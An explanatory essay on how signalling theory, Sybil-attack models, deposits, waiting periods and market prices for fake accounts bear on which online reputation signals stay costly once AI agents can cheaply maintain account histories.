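# Which online reputation signals stay costly once AI agents can fake an account's history

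## What a reputation signal is and why its cost matters

A reputation signal is anything observable about an account that other people or their software use to guess how it will behave. Online, the main signal is the account's engagement history, which includes its age, posts, reviews, followers, ratings and finished work. Buyers check a seller's history before sending money, and volunteers who maintain open-source software check a contributor's history before accepting a stranger's code. Both practices rely on a long, good history being hard to fake, but language models have made faking one much easier. AI agents, which are language models with tools, memory and instructions that carry out tasks over many steps, can now run an account as well as write for it. Some agents also work under their own accounts, so strangers have to judge them by the same kind of history.

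*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots under his usual name and under new seller identities. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. Because the seller was the same and the lots were matched, the history explains the difference. The exact figure may not carry over to other markets, since the experiment covered one dealer and one kind of goods.

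A buyer who saw only the account could reason that the seller had given earlier customers what they paid for, would probably deal fairly again, and had a good name to lose. A swindler could build up the same feedback first, but buyers assume, usually without spelling it out, that few would bother, because a long run of real sales is a lot of work just to cheat someone over postcards. If building it up took almost no effort, the feedback would look the same, but buyers could no longer infer from it that the seller would probably deal fairly.

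### Spence's model

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an inference of this kind holds. He considered an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them and has to judge by what they present. He used "signals" for attributes that applicants can change at a cost, such as education, and "indices" for those they cannot change at will, such as age.

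His numerical example has two groups of workers. A Group I worker produces 1 and a Group II worker produces 2. Schooling of amount y costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker only y/2, where cost includes time and mental strain as well as money. Schooling adds nothing to what anyone produces. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least some amount y\* of schooling belongs to Group II, and so pays 2 to those people and 1 to everyone else. Nobody then has a reason to buy any amount other than zero or exactly y\*, since anything else adds cost without adding pay. Each worker compares two options:

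- A Group I worker earns 1 without schooling and 2 − y\* with it, and so does without if y\* is above 1.
- A Group II worker earns 1 without schooling and 2 − y\*/2 with it, and so buys it if y\* is below 2.

For any y\* between 1 and 2, the two groups behave as the employer expected, so the employer keeps the same belief and the arrangement persists. Economists call this a separating outcome, in which only the able (or, in other settings, the honest) send the signal, so anyone who sees it learns something about the sender.

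The same market can also settle into pooling, where everyone sends the signal or no one does, so it carries no information. Let q be the share of workers in Group I, so that the average worker produces 2 − q. If the employer pays that average to people without schooling, and pays 2 only above a threshold higher than 2q, nobody gains from schooling. If the employer instead pays the average to people with schooling and 1 to people without, and y\* is below 1 − q, everyone gets schooling. Schooling then distinguishes no one, but workers who skip it lose more in wages than they save. When fake histories are easy to produce, they push a website towards this second kind of pooling, in which every account needs a respectable history because a blank one looks bad.

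Spence's critical assumption is that signalling costs fall as productivity rises. If schooling cost both groups the same, employers could not use it to tell them apart, however high the cost. The cost difference is necessary but not sufficient, because schooling must also be available in suitable amounts. If it came only in amounts of one unit or three, one unit would not deter Group I and three would cost Group II too much. Once schooling separates the groups, requiring more of it does not help employers sort applicants. Raising the required level y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 only increases a Group II worker's cost from 0.55 to 0.95. Where the groups are of equal size, everyone, including Group II, would be better off without signalling.

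### The price of lying

A signal can be believable without being costly to its honest sender. Biologists long held the opposite view, called the handicap principle, and the peacock's tail was their standard example. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) presents a counterexample. In its simplest model, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one at no cost, but advertising more than that is fatal. The cost of false signals keeps every animal honest, even though no animal sends one. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to a general class of models, in which an honest signal can have any cost for its sender, including a negative one.

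There is some experimental support. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which a sender of hidden quality, high or low, showed one of two symbols to a receiver, who then decided whether to hand over a resource. All senders wanted it. Receivers did well only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing the rest. The prize was 1,200 forints, and the researchers varied what the symbols cost:

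| Extra cost of the dearer symbol | Signals that matched the sender's quality |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| 1,500 forints for every sender | 56% |
| 1,500 for low-quality senders, 200 for high-quality senders | 71% |

Honesty did not differ significantly whether high-quality senders paid for their symbol, sent it free or earned a little by sending it. Receivers benefited less than one might expect from the 71%. They chose correctly 58% of the time under the best conditions, against 48% when the symbols cost the same. So a cost gap makes honest signalling possible, but people may be slow to discover and rely on honest signalling.

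A false signal can cost a liar something when they produce it or later, when someone finds out. Kirmani and Rao (2000) made this distinction in *No Pain, No Gain* for firms that want to convince customers of a product's quality. As a marketing text on LibreTexts explains their scheme, a firm that advertises heavily spends the money whether the product is good or bad, and recovers it only if customers come back. A warranty costs the firm money mainly when the product fails. An engagement history built by hand resembles the advertising because the effort comes first, while a deposit that a platform can confiscate after fraud resembles the warranty.

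Whether punishment can keep a signal honest, or the signal must be costly to produce, depends largely on whether anyone can check it. Lachmann and his co-authors compare the peacock with the male sparrow, whose black bib indicates fighting ability. The bib takes almost no resources to grow, but rivals can test it by starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. A peahen cannot test a male's genes before she chooses him, so the cost of growing the tail has to keep the signal honest. Where honesty depends on production cost, senders gain from finding less costly ways to make the same signal, and enough such discoveries can make the system collapse. Where it depends on punishment, the punishers control the cost and have little reason to lower it. Language models are a less costly way to produce any signal that consists of written text.

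A weakness of punishment is that it can fall on honest signallers by mistake. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into harmful fights. A platform that punishes fraud severely has to be good at recognising it, or it will punish some honest members too.

### A worked example

Suppose a good record on some marketplace is worth 100 to whoever holds it. An honest user gets one for 10, because the record is a by-product of sales that happen anyway. A faker has to invent customers, write their reviews and keep up the deception by hand, which costs 150. The honest user gains 90 and the faker would lose 50, so only honest users hold a good record and observers can rely on it.

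If the faker's cost falls to 5, faking brings a profit of 95, so everyone holds a good record and seeing one doesn't change an observer's odds that a user is honest. This happens even though the honest user's cost and the text of the record stay the same.

The record's value would soon fall below 100. If half the accounts are honest and a dishonest one is worth nothing to deal with, observers who understand the situation will value a record at 50, and both groups will still find it worth having. If only 8 accounts in 100 are honest, a record is worth 8. Honest users, for whom a record costs 10, stop building one, while fakers, for whom it costs 5, continue for as long as observers are slow to notice. By then, a polished record is a reason for suspicion. Something like this reversal has happened on a freelance platform. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that stronger written applications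 there were associated with more effort before language models, but with less effort when applicants used the platform's own AI writing tool.

A record separates honest users from fakers when its value lies above the honest user's cost and below the faker's. If the honest user paid nothing, or 60, the fakers would still stay away at a cost of 150, and the record would work as before. If the costs were 90 and 95, the record would be useless even though both costs were high. The same record can be good evidence for one purpose and bad evidence for another, because a faker who expects to steal 400 through the account will spend 150 on it.

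Charging everyone a fee does not repair the damage either, because the faker now has the lower cost and a uniform fee drives out honest users first. With a fee of 92, an honest user would pay a total of 102 and leave, while a faker would pay 97 and stay. A penalty can work better. If a platform takes 300 from each faker it catches, and catches half of them, faking costs an extra 150 on average. If it also punishes one honest user in twenty by mistake, the average cost to honest users rises by 15, to 25, which is still far below 100. The penalty works only if the platform can collect the 300, and it can't if the owner can abandon the account without losing anything.

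### What a fake history is made of

The faker's cost in the example is a single number. In practice it has five parts:

- getting an identity, which may take an email address, a phone number or a registration fee;
- producing the content, meaning the posts, reviews, replies and code that fill the history;
- elapsed time, since an account three years old needs three years;
- money at risk, such as a stake, which is a deposit that the holder forfeits after proven misconduct;
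- a human body or another person's word, as when somebody has to appear in person, or when one party signs a statement about another (an attestation).

Language models mainly reduce the cost of producing content and maintaining accounts. A person once had to remember what each false persona had claimed, answer its messages and keep it posting at plausible hours. An agent can do this for many accounts at once. This lowers the cost of a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities that pose as independent, because most of the expense of each extra identity used to be the time a person spent running it.

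Signals that seemed plausible a short while ago look weak by this measure. *On costly signalling in DAOs* (Allen, Potts and colleagues, 2024) studies decentralised autonomous organisations, online groups that coordinate work and money through blockchain software and often know their workers only by pseudonym. The costly signals it identifies include fluency in a group's current memes, regularly posting "gm" (good morning) in its channels, and a score from a tool called SourceCred that reflects engagement, length of membership and continued activity. It treats the memes as costly because a pretender risks being exposed by an embarrassing mistake. A language model supplied with the group's recent chat makes few such mistakes, and it can keep posting "gm" indefinitely. Length of membership is the only one of these that still takes as long to build up as it did before.

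Time is an unusual signaling cost, though. Software can't make a year pass faster, but waiting takes no effort, and one person can age a thousand accounts at once. Spence classed age as an index because people cannot alter it. Accounts can change hands, however, so a newcomer may be able to buy an old one.

Money at risk still works as a signal, because losing a deposit hurts an agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it) as much as it hurts anyone. Another person's word works only if that person is real and independent. Allen and his co-authors describe Dework, a job marketplace that issues a digital receipt for each finished task, naming the organisation, the worker and the reviewer. A faker would find it hard to get such a receipt from a stranger who cares about their own standing, but could get one with almost no effort or expense by using another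 of their own accounts as the reviewer.

The effect of cheap writing therefore depends on what makes up the 150. If it was 5 for an identity and 145 for content and upkeep, the cost of faking the record drops to 5 and the record no longer deters fakers. If it was 5 for an identity, 25 for content and 120 in money that a faker can expect to lose, the cost drops only to 125. That is still more than the 100 the record is worth, so fakers stay away.

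### Mental proof

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) makes the general argument that AI weakens signals of effort and thought. It defines a mental proof as an observable action that certifies a fact about someone's mind, such as what the person knows, values or intends. People need these proofs most when someone could gain by lying and nobody can enforce honesty, which is the usual situation between strangers online.

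Mental proofs work in two ways. The first is signalling as Spence described it, with thought as the cost. People have limited attention, so a careful message shows that its writer thought the recipient worth it. Sometimes the benefit rather than the cost differs between senders. Two people may find a message equally tiresome to write, but only the one who wants a lasting relationship writes it. The second is proof of knowledge, a concept from cryptography, in which a person demonstrates an ability by doing something that would be very hard without it, as in a technical interview. A sincere apology works in both ways, since it shows that the offender understands the harm and cared enough to think it through. Generated text can imitate such an apology without the understanding or the care.

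The damage depends on how the costs change. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that if AI lets people who once found a task hard do it at the same cost as people who found it easy, the signal collapses, whereas if it halves the cost for both, some signalling power remains. In the marketplace example, halving both costs leaves the honest user at 5 and the faker at 75. A record worth 100 then no longer keeps fakers out, but one worth 50 still does. A signal that has become less costly may therefore keep working for small transactions after it has failed for large ones.

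Reputation systems spare strangers from having to prove themselves afresh each time. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe these systems as providing a record of past acts of mental proof, and once those acts take no effort, a record of them is not worth much more than the acts. Large numbers of supporters lose value as evidence in the same way. When many people each go to some trouble to express a view, that is evidence that the view is widespread. But once it is common knowledge that a machine can produce the same display without effort, Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect observers to discount sincere people along with the fakes.

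The burden falls unevenly. Their example is a student in a country without a working accreditation system, who could once win a busy professor's attention with a thoughtful email. A student from a well-known university has other ways to be believed. Online, a newcomer with no history and no one to vouch for them is in the first student's position.

This argument has two limits. First, signalling can be wasteful, as Spence showed and as Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge, so losing a signal sometimes leaves people better off, depending on what replaces it. Second, a signal can fail for one quality and still work for another. Spence noted that a signal's cost may track one kind of ability but not a different kind. A long list of working contributions to a software project is still decent evidence that whoever runs the account, with whatever tools, can deliver working code. It used to be evidence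 of commitment as well, because years of unpaid evenings were a lot to give up for a chance to slip in something malicious. That inference depended on the contributor spending those evenings, which an operator with an agent no longer has to do.

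## What formal models say about cheap identities, deposits and waiting periods

The marketplace example gave the price of one fake record. Fakers usually want many accounts, either to make one look well supported or to have a spare when a platform closes one, so the price of an extra identity matters too. Economists and computer scientists have studied that price for more than two decades, mostly with formal models, in which they derive conclusions from a few exact assumptions.

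### Telling strangers apart

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proves that, without a central authority to vouch for them, strangers on a network cannot show each other that they are separate parties, except under conditions that Douceur considered unrealistic. He calls the real parties entities and the names they appear under identities. His model makes checking identities easier than it would be in practice, since every message arrives and nobody can break encryption. Even so, without an authority, a participant who wants to know whether two identities belong to different entities can only test them herself or rely on reports from identities she has already accepted.

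A test helps only if one entity could not pass it for two identities at once. One of Douceur's examples is a computing puzzle that takes many guesses to solve and one step to check, which each identity must solve within a time limit. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest honest participant, so an attacker with 500 times that participant's computing power can solve 500 puzzles in the time allowed and pass as 500 identities. The checker also has to test everyone at the same moment. If newcomers are tested one by one, an attacker can use the same computer to pass under one name after another, without limit.

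Vouching has similar problems. Suppose the checker accepts any identity that ten accepted identities vouch for. Ten cooperating attackers, or fewer with enough computing power, can then vouch for as many invented identities as they like. An attacker can also get honest participants to vouch if they run their tests at different times. With 1,000 such participants, one attacker with an ordinary computer can pass ten participants' tests under one name, another ten under a second name, and so on, for a total of 100 accepted identities.

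For these checks to work without an authority, all participants would need nearly identical resources and would have to test every identity at the same time. The number of vouchers required would also have to exceed the number of attackers. Douceur thought no large system could meet these conditions. An authority can be easy to overlook. For example, a system that tells its members apart by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and Douceur warned that a change in how they are allocated can unintentionally remove the protection.

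Douceur's result shows what is possible but not what it costs. Many websites have managed without strong identity checks because a person could keep up only a few accounts at once, so human attention worked a little like one of Douceur's tests. An operator with agents is now like the attacker with 500 times the computing power.

Limits on how much each account may do don't solve the problem by themselves, because a faker can open more accounts. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, concludes that such limits work only if identities have a cost. Prost also cites a theorem by Cheng and Friedman that no rating formula that treats all accounts alike can be immune to invented ones. Setting up an authority to ensure that each entity gets only one identity is also hard. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers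 no method for doing this, and that in practice someone has to do it by hand or in person.

### Why newcomers pay dues

If an identity is free to create, its owner loses little by abandoning it. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much the possibility of whitewashing harms everyone else.

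In their game, players are paired at random in every round, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but a player can switch to a new identifier at no cost.

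If players had to keep their identifiers, a mild rule would be enough to deter cheating. Everyone cooperates, but defects for one round against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating isn't worthwhile unless the player is likely to leave first.

When identifiers are free, a cheat comes back as a newcomer and gets friendly treatment. In theory, players could keep everyone honest by threatening to defect forever if anyone defects even once. But then a single accidental defection, or one vandal, would end cooperation for the whole community, and in a large community someone defects by accident in almost every round.

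Friedman and Resnick's alternative is that newcomers pay dues. When a veteran with a clean record meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran is allowed to defect in some rounds, chosen by a public random draw. Suppose each player has a 10% chance of leaving after each round (α = 0.1), and so stays for ten rounds on average. A veteran who cheats gains 1 and must return as a newcomer. In a round when veterans collect dues, the returning player loses 2 if paired with a veteran, which happens nine times in ten, and forgoes 1 if paired with another newcomer. That averages 1.9, or 1.71 after allowing for the 10% chance that the player has left. Veterans therefore need to collect dues in 1/1.71, or about 58%, of rounds to make cheating unprofitable.

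Each time a veteran collects from a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 points and the veteran gains only 1, so the pair loses 1 overall. Over a typical stay, a player earns about 9.5 points instead of 10. Average welfare per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), so communities with higher turnover (α) lose more. The loss is 5% at α = 0.1 and 11% at α = 0.2.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, at least in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one that takes from newcomers to give to veterans. Newcomers must on average be worse off than veterans, by enough that a veteran doesn't want to become a newcomer again, and this transfer creates that gap with the least waste. Having newcomers start with small transactions and build up slowly also deters whitewashing, but it wastes more because nobody receives what the newcomers give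 up.

Real communities collect dues in various ways. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send their cards first. The 8.1% that buyers held back from the postcard dealer's new identities looks like dues too. A later paper, *The Evolution of Cooperation Under Cheap Pseudonyms*, models players who switch to whatever strategy does well. It finds that players who judge others by their record can defeat whitewashers only if they seldom cooperate with strangers, which again lowers welfare. An AI agent's identity is unusually easy to replace, so an honest operator who often launches new agents should expect to owe dues for each of them.

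An entry fee is an explicit form of dues, and it wastes nothing because somebody receives the money. It works badly when people differ in wealth. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a rich player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor player does. With α still at 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop rich players from cheating and re-registering, but a poor player can expect to gain at most 10 in total from taking part.

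Their preferred solution is an identifier that its holder cannot replace. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one identifier for them in each social setting, such as a group of support forums. The person hides the identifier in a way that lets the intermediary sign it without reading it, so even the intermediary cannot connect it to the person. Holders of ordinary identifiers then look suspicious, because they have kept the option of disappearing. Newcomers with certified identifiers can be trusted from their first day, and poor users aren't excluded. Today's proofs of personhood follow much the same idea, using credentials that show the holder is a real person who has not already received one. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) also argues for making people accountable through lasting standing under a pseudonym instead of through their public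 names.

This solution brings back the authority that Douceur's result calls for, and someone must decide how much activity each setting should cover. One identifier for all online auctions would let a bad record follow a seller to every auction site, but it would also link sales that the seller may have good reasons to keep separate. For AI agents, the certified identifier would have to belong to the operator, who could otherwise replace an agent with a bad record in seconds.

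### When a deposit separates honest users from cheats

Friedman and Resnick mention deposits only in a footnote, as an alternative to fees. Honest users get a deposit back, unlike a fee, but somebody has to judge who has cheated.

Suppose a platform asks each new account for a deposit D and returns it after T years, unless it finds that the holder cheated, in which case it keeps all of it. The holder gives up the interest that the money would have earned elsewhere, which is rDT at a yearly rate r. If the platform punishes a cheat with probability p and wrongly punishes an honest user with probability q, their expected losses are:

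- for the cheat, rDT + pD;
- for the honest user, rDT + qD.

Suppose the deposit is 500, the interest rate is 5%, the lock lasts one year, and the chance of losing the deposit is p = 0.8 for a cheat and q = 0.01 for an honest user. Each loses 25 in interest. The cheat also expects to lose 400 of the deposit and the honest user 5, for totals of 425 and 30. An honest user will join if the account is worth more than 30 to them, and a cheat will stay away if they expect to gain less than 425.

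More generally, if the account is worth V to an honest user and G to a cheat, the deposit separates them when D is above G/(rT + p) and below V/(rT + q). With these probabilities, some deposit will do that as long as G is less than about 14 times V. The interest is the same for both, so the whole gap of 395 between their losses comes from the difference between p and q. A deposit is therefore only as good as the judgement behind it. The following cases keep the deposit at 500 and change one thing at a time:

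| Change | Cheat's expected loss | Honest user's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 425 | 30 |
| The platform punishes only 5% of cheats | 50 | 30 |
| The platform wrongly punishes 10% of honest users | 425 | 75 |
| The lock lasts five years | 525 | 130 |
| The honest user has to borrow at 40% | 425 | 205 |

A deposit is most likely to fail because p, the chance that a cheat loses it, is too low. Language models don't reduce the 500 at stake, but they may make cheating harder to recognise, which would lower p and the cheat's expected loss. The expected loss also shrinks if the lock is too short, because a buyer who discovers a fraud after the platform has returned the deposit cannot take anything from the seller. A longer lock raises the interest cost for everyone, so it's worth having only if it gives victims time to notice and complain.

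The deposit also fails when the cheat's gain is larger than the expected loss, and one account can add up gains from many people. A deposit of 500 deters a seller from cheating one buyer out of 400, but not from taking 40 from each of twenty buyers in the same week, for a total of 800. The deposit has to cover everything the account could take before somebody catches it, or the platform has to limit how much business an account can have open at once.

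Finally, honest users may not have the money for a deposit, while a professional fraudster may well have it. Someone with savings of 300 cannot post a deposit of 500, however trustworthy they are, and the borrower in the table would need to value the account at over 205 for the deposit to be worthwhile.

The same trade-off appears in recent models of AI agent markets. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies stakes in markets where agents have no persistent identity. Within the model's assumed range, a larger stake does not widen the set of cases in which cheating pays. Outside that range, the return an operator forgoes by locking up the stake could exceed the fee for honest work, so a larger stake might make cheating more attractive. For example, an operator who earns 20 a year from an agent's honest work would lose money on a stake of 500 if that sum could earn 5% interest, or 25 a year, elsewhere.

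*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies operators who put up a stake to run AI models for others. If each penalty were a fixed share of the remaining stake, later penalties would shrink as the stake did, so the paper's rule takes a larger share as an operator's public record becomes more suspicious. To keep operators from escaping a suspicious record by registering again, the rule treats every new operator as somewhat suspect from the start. The upper bound on an honest newcomer's expected losses to penalties grows in proportion to that initial suspicion. The harsher penalties for newcomers are a form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

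### What waiting costs

Platforms can also impose a waiting period, for example by letting accounts vote, sell or post links only after a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a fake account costs 0.10 to open and 0.50 a month to maintain, and that half of the fakes survive the platform's checks for a year. Each account costs 6.10 over the year, and the faker must start two for every one that survives, so an aged account costs 12.20. If the platform removes the failures halfway through the year on average, the faker spends less on upkeep and the cost falls to 9.20.

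Aging a thousand accounts costs 12,200 and takes the same year as aging one. A deposit of 500 on each would tie up 500,000, and a faker who cheated with all of them would expect to lose 425,000. Waiting time does not meet the basic requirement for one of Douceur's tests, because one party can use the same hour to age any number of identities. Agents also make upkeep cheaper. If upkeep fell to 0.05 a month, an aged account would cost 1.40.

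An account's age is the hardest thing to fake only if the attacker needs an old account today, has none and can't buy one. Some people who build identity checks for AI agents make the broader claim that age is always the hardest thing to fake, because a script can create a hundred accounts in under a minute but can't create one that is two years old. Attackers can get around this by using accounts they opened last year or buying old ones on the markets where people sell them.

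Waiting periods can hurt honest people more than fakers. An honest newcomer who would have got 100 worth of use from an account in its first year loses that use. A faker who opens a new batch of accounts every month gets a batch of aged accounts every month after the first year, at 12.20 each.

Waiting does force an attacker to plan ahead. If a project announces a reward for its users and pays only accounts that were already a year old at the announcement, a faker must have guessed at least a year earlier that such accounts would be useful. Waiting also limits whitewashing by anyone who has no spare accounts. With a one-year wait, such a seller whose account the platform closes in March cannot start trading again until the following March.

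The wait also gives the platform time to look for fakes, and its success at finding them affects the price of an aged account more than the length of the wait does. With the same costs, an aged account costs 61 if one fake in ten survives the year and 610 if one in a hundred does. If half the fakes survive each year, requiring three years instead of one raises the price only from 12.20 to about 85. One year of close examination can therefore raise the price more than several years of waiting with little examination. Close examination will also remove some honest accounts by mistake, the same problem that q represents in the deposit calculation.

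### What an additional identity really costs

Buying a phone number or posting a deposit costs money each time, so these seem to be better barriers than time, although a platform that requires a phone number for every account may accept the same number for several. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Identity Amortization* how much cheaper this reuse makes a Sybil attack.

Suppose a resource costs K and can support up to m identities, and each identity also has its own cost c, such as the price of an email account. Someone who buys a separate resource for each of g identities pays g(K + c). Someone who shares resources pays gc plus K for each resource needed, so the average cost per identity approaches K/m + c as g grows. The next identity costs only c if an existing resource has room for it, and K + c otherwise. A defence designer who assumes every identity costs K + c can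 therefore overestimate the cost of an attack by a factor of up to m.

Maleki and colleagues apply this to prices that other researchers published in 2014 for phone-verified Google accounts. A single verification code cost $0.14 and verified one account. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42, and they assume it could verify five accounts. Each account also needed its own email account and someone paid to solve a CAPTCHA, which together cost $0.0057.

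An honest user needs one account and pays about $0.146. Sixty accounts that share SIM cards cost $2.02 with the cheapest cards and $5.38 with the most expensive. A per-account estimate gives $8.74, which is too high by a factor of 4.3 for the cheapest cards and 1.6 for the most expensive. Adding an account to a card that still has room costs $0.0057, about 1/25 of what the honest user pays.

Sharing a resource across identities saves money only if a fully used resource costs less per identity than the cheapest way to get a single identity. A $0.42 card costs as much as three codes, so a faker starts to save with the fourth account, and a limit of three accounts per number removes the saving. If the card costs $0.14, it saves money from the second account, and only a limit of one account per number would remove the saving.

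Maleki and colleagues compared several ways for a platform to respond, letting the faker switch to whatever was cheapest after each change. The results below are for 60 fake accounts and $0.42 cards, where the starting overestimate is 1.62:

| Change | Added cost to the faker | Added cost to an honest user with one account | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unshared cost rises by $0.01 | $0.60 | $0.01 | 1.56 |
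| Price of a code rises by $0.01 | none | $0.01 | 1.74 |
| Price of a SIM card rises by $0.01 | $0.12 | none | 1.59 |
| At most four accounts per number | $1.26 | none | 1.32 |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | none | 1.00 |

Making codes more expensive hurts only honest users, because the faker doesn't buy codes. Limiting how many accounts can share a number works best in this comparison, but the model leaves out the harm to people with good reasons for having several accounts on one number. To enforce the limit, the platform must also record which accounts share a number, and that record can help it find accounts that may have the same owner.

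Market prices give some evidence that fakers did share. The cheapest phone-verified accounts sold for $0.085 each, less than the $0.146 it would have cost to verify one separately. Maleki and colleagues note that this fits sharing but doesn't prove it, because sellers may have found a cheaper resource. The prices are also old, and the real limit on accounts per card may have been higher than five, because five is the smallest size among the clusters that together held 58% of abusive accounts. With recent code prices, the overestimate ranges from 1.2 to 4.3.

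Their other case is Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from by passing it through volunteers' computers, called relays. Tor limits how many relays may share one internet address, so an attacker who wants many relays needs many addresses. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to four, and then to eight. Before the change, 2,814 relays helped users find hidden websites, and an attacker would have had to add 938 to control a quarter of the group. Raising the limit from two to eight reduced the number of addresses needed for this from 469 to 118.

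An attacker's savings depend on the price of an address relative to the cost of running a relay, which Maleki and colleagues could not find. If the two are equal, the attack becomes 25% cheaper, and if an address costs twenty times as much, 68% cheaper. The number of honest relays in the role then grew by 54% in about half a year, so an attacker needs more relays for the same share. With this growth, the attack costs 16% more than before the limit rose if the two prices are equal, but 51% less if an address costs twenty times as much. These are calculated costs, and Maleki and colleagues do not claim that anyone exploited the higher limit.

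The same reasoning applies to waiting periods and deposits. An operator can age any number of accounts at the same time, so an aged account costs only what the operator spends to open it, maintain it and replace the ones that fail. Identities can also share a deposit unless each one needs its own. If a marketplace lets an operator register fifty agents against one deposit of 500, each agent has only 10 behind it. The operator may still behave well for fear of losing the 500, but will cheat if all fifty agents together can take more than the expected loss before the platform reacts. A buyer who sees "backed by a deposit of 500" on each of the fifty agents would badly underestimate the risk.

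### Whether a platform wants to stop fakes

Most of these defences need a platform to enforce them. Huang and Liu (2025), in *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts*, examine whether a platform would want to do so. In their model, an influencer with good or poor content can buy fake followers. Some consumers recognise good content and decide first whether to follow. The rest infer quality from the follower count. An advertiser then pays according to how many real people it expects to reach, and the platform takes a share. The platform can make fake accounts more expensive by fighting them, but its checks also annoy real users, who then follow less.

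When fake followers are cheap, a low-quality influencer buys enough of them to match a high-quality one's early following, so uninformed consumers can't tell the two apart, an outcome called pooling. At a somewhat higher price, only the high-quality influencer buys fakes, just enough to make matching the total too expensive for the other. At a still higher price, neither buys any, and consumers can tell them apart by their real follower counts.

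In Huang and Liu's model, more effort against fake followers can increase their number. Suppose good content has a quality of 20 and poor content 5, and that 100 of every 1,000 consumers recognise quality. The share of these 100 who follow an influencer is 1 − (cost of following ÷ quality). If the cost is 1, then 95 follow a good influencer and 80 a poor one, who needs 15 fakes to match the good one. If extra checks raise the cost to 2, the numbers fall to 90 and 60, and the poor influencer needs 30 fakes. The number of fakes can also jump when the good influencer starts buying them. Huang and Liu conclude that a platform should judge its success by whether users can tell good influencers from poor ones, not by how many fakes remain.

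A platform that cares only about profit never fights fakes. In the same example, with a following cost of 1 and equal numbers of good and poor influencers, the 900 uninformed consumers expect a quality of 12.5 under pooling, and 828 of them follow. If they could tell the two types apart, 855 would follow a good influencer and 720 a poor one, an average of about 788. Pooling therefore brings more real followers and more advertising revenue, and the platform also saves the expense of fighting fakes. A platform that gives some weight to its users' welfare may do enough to end the pooling, but never more than the users would choose, and often less.

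Users don't want the maximum effort either, because further checks only annoy them once they can tell influencers apart. Better detection technology can benefit both sides, since it raises the price of fakes with less trouble for real users. A law that raises the price of fakes helps only once the price is high enough to make pooling unprofitable. Until then, a poor influencer has to fill the same gap, so the number of fakes doesn't fall. A registry of AI agents that attracts business by its size could have a similar reason to leave invented agents in place, although the model doesn't cover that case.

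The model has a single platform, so users have no competitor to move to. Its fake accounts inflate popularity but don't steal from users. Huang and Liu expect platforms to have stronger reasons to act against fakes that harm users directly. On a marketplace, for example, a buyer who pays a fake seller may blame the site and stop using it.

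## What fake accounts and fake engagement cost to buy

Some of the costs in these models have market prices, because people openly sell phone verifications, ready-made accounts, followers, likes and comments. When several sellers compete, the price of a fake account should settle near the cost of making one, plus a margin. If a platform adds a check that costs sellers another 20 cents per account, the price should rise by about 20 cents. The market price is therefore a rough measure of how much a platform's defences add to a faker's costs. It also limits those costs, since a faker who can't get past a check can pay someone who can.

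Prices for fake accounts and engagement can mislead. They rise with demand, at least until sellers find more stock. The platform may delete a cheap account the day after it is sold, and buyers may never have paid the advertised price. Governments that run influence campaigns often have their own infrastructure, and their costs don't appear on any public price list.

### Phone verification

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone number before opening the account. Vendors with large stocks of numbers sell these codes one at a time. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

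According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team found seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. The index uses four vendors at a time, chosen because they published their prices and stock and sold codes of comparable quality. A script collects the price and stock for each combination of country and platform. The averages give more weight to prices with more codes on offer, so they reflect what sellers ask and have in stock, which may differ from what they sell.

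In the year to July 2025, an SMS verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules, but the averages don't show how much each contributes.

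Most honest users in Japan already have a phone number, so they pay nothing extra when a website asks for one, while a faker pays about $5 per account. Spence's model requires this kind of cost difference. But the Japanese price offers less protection on platforms that hide where an account comes from, because a faker can use a number from whichever accepted country is cheapest. For example, a faker who wants to reach Japanese readers on Facebook can register with a British number, and most readers will never know.

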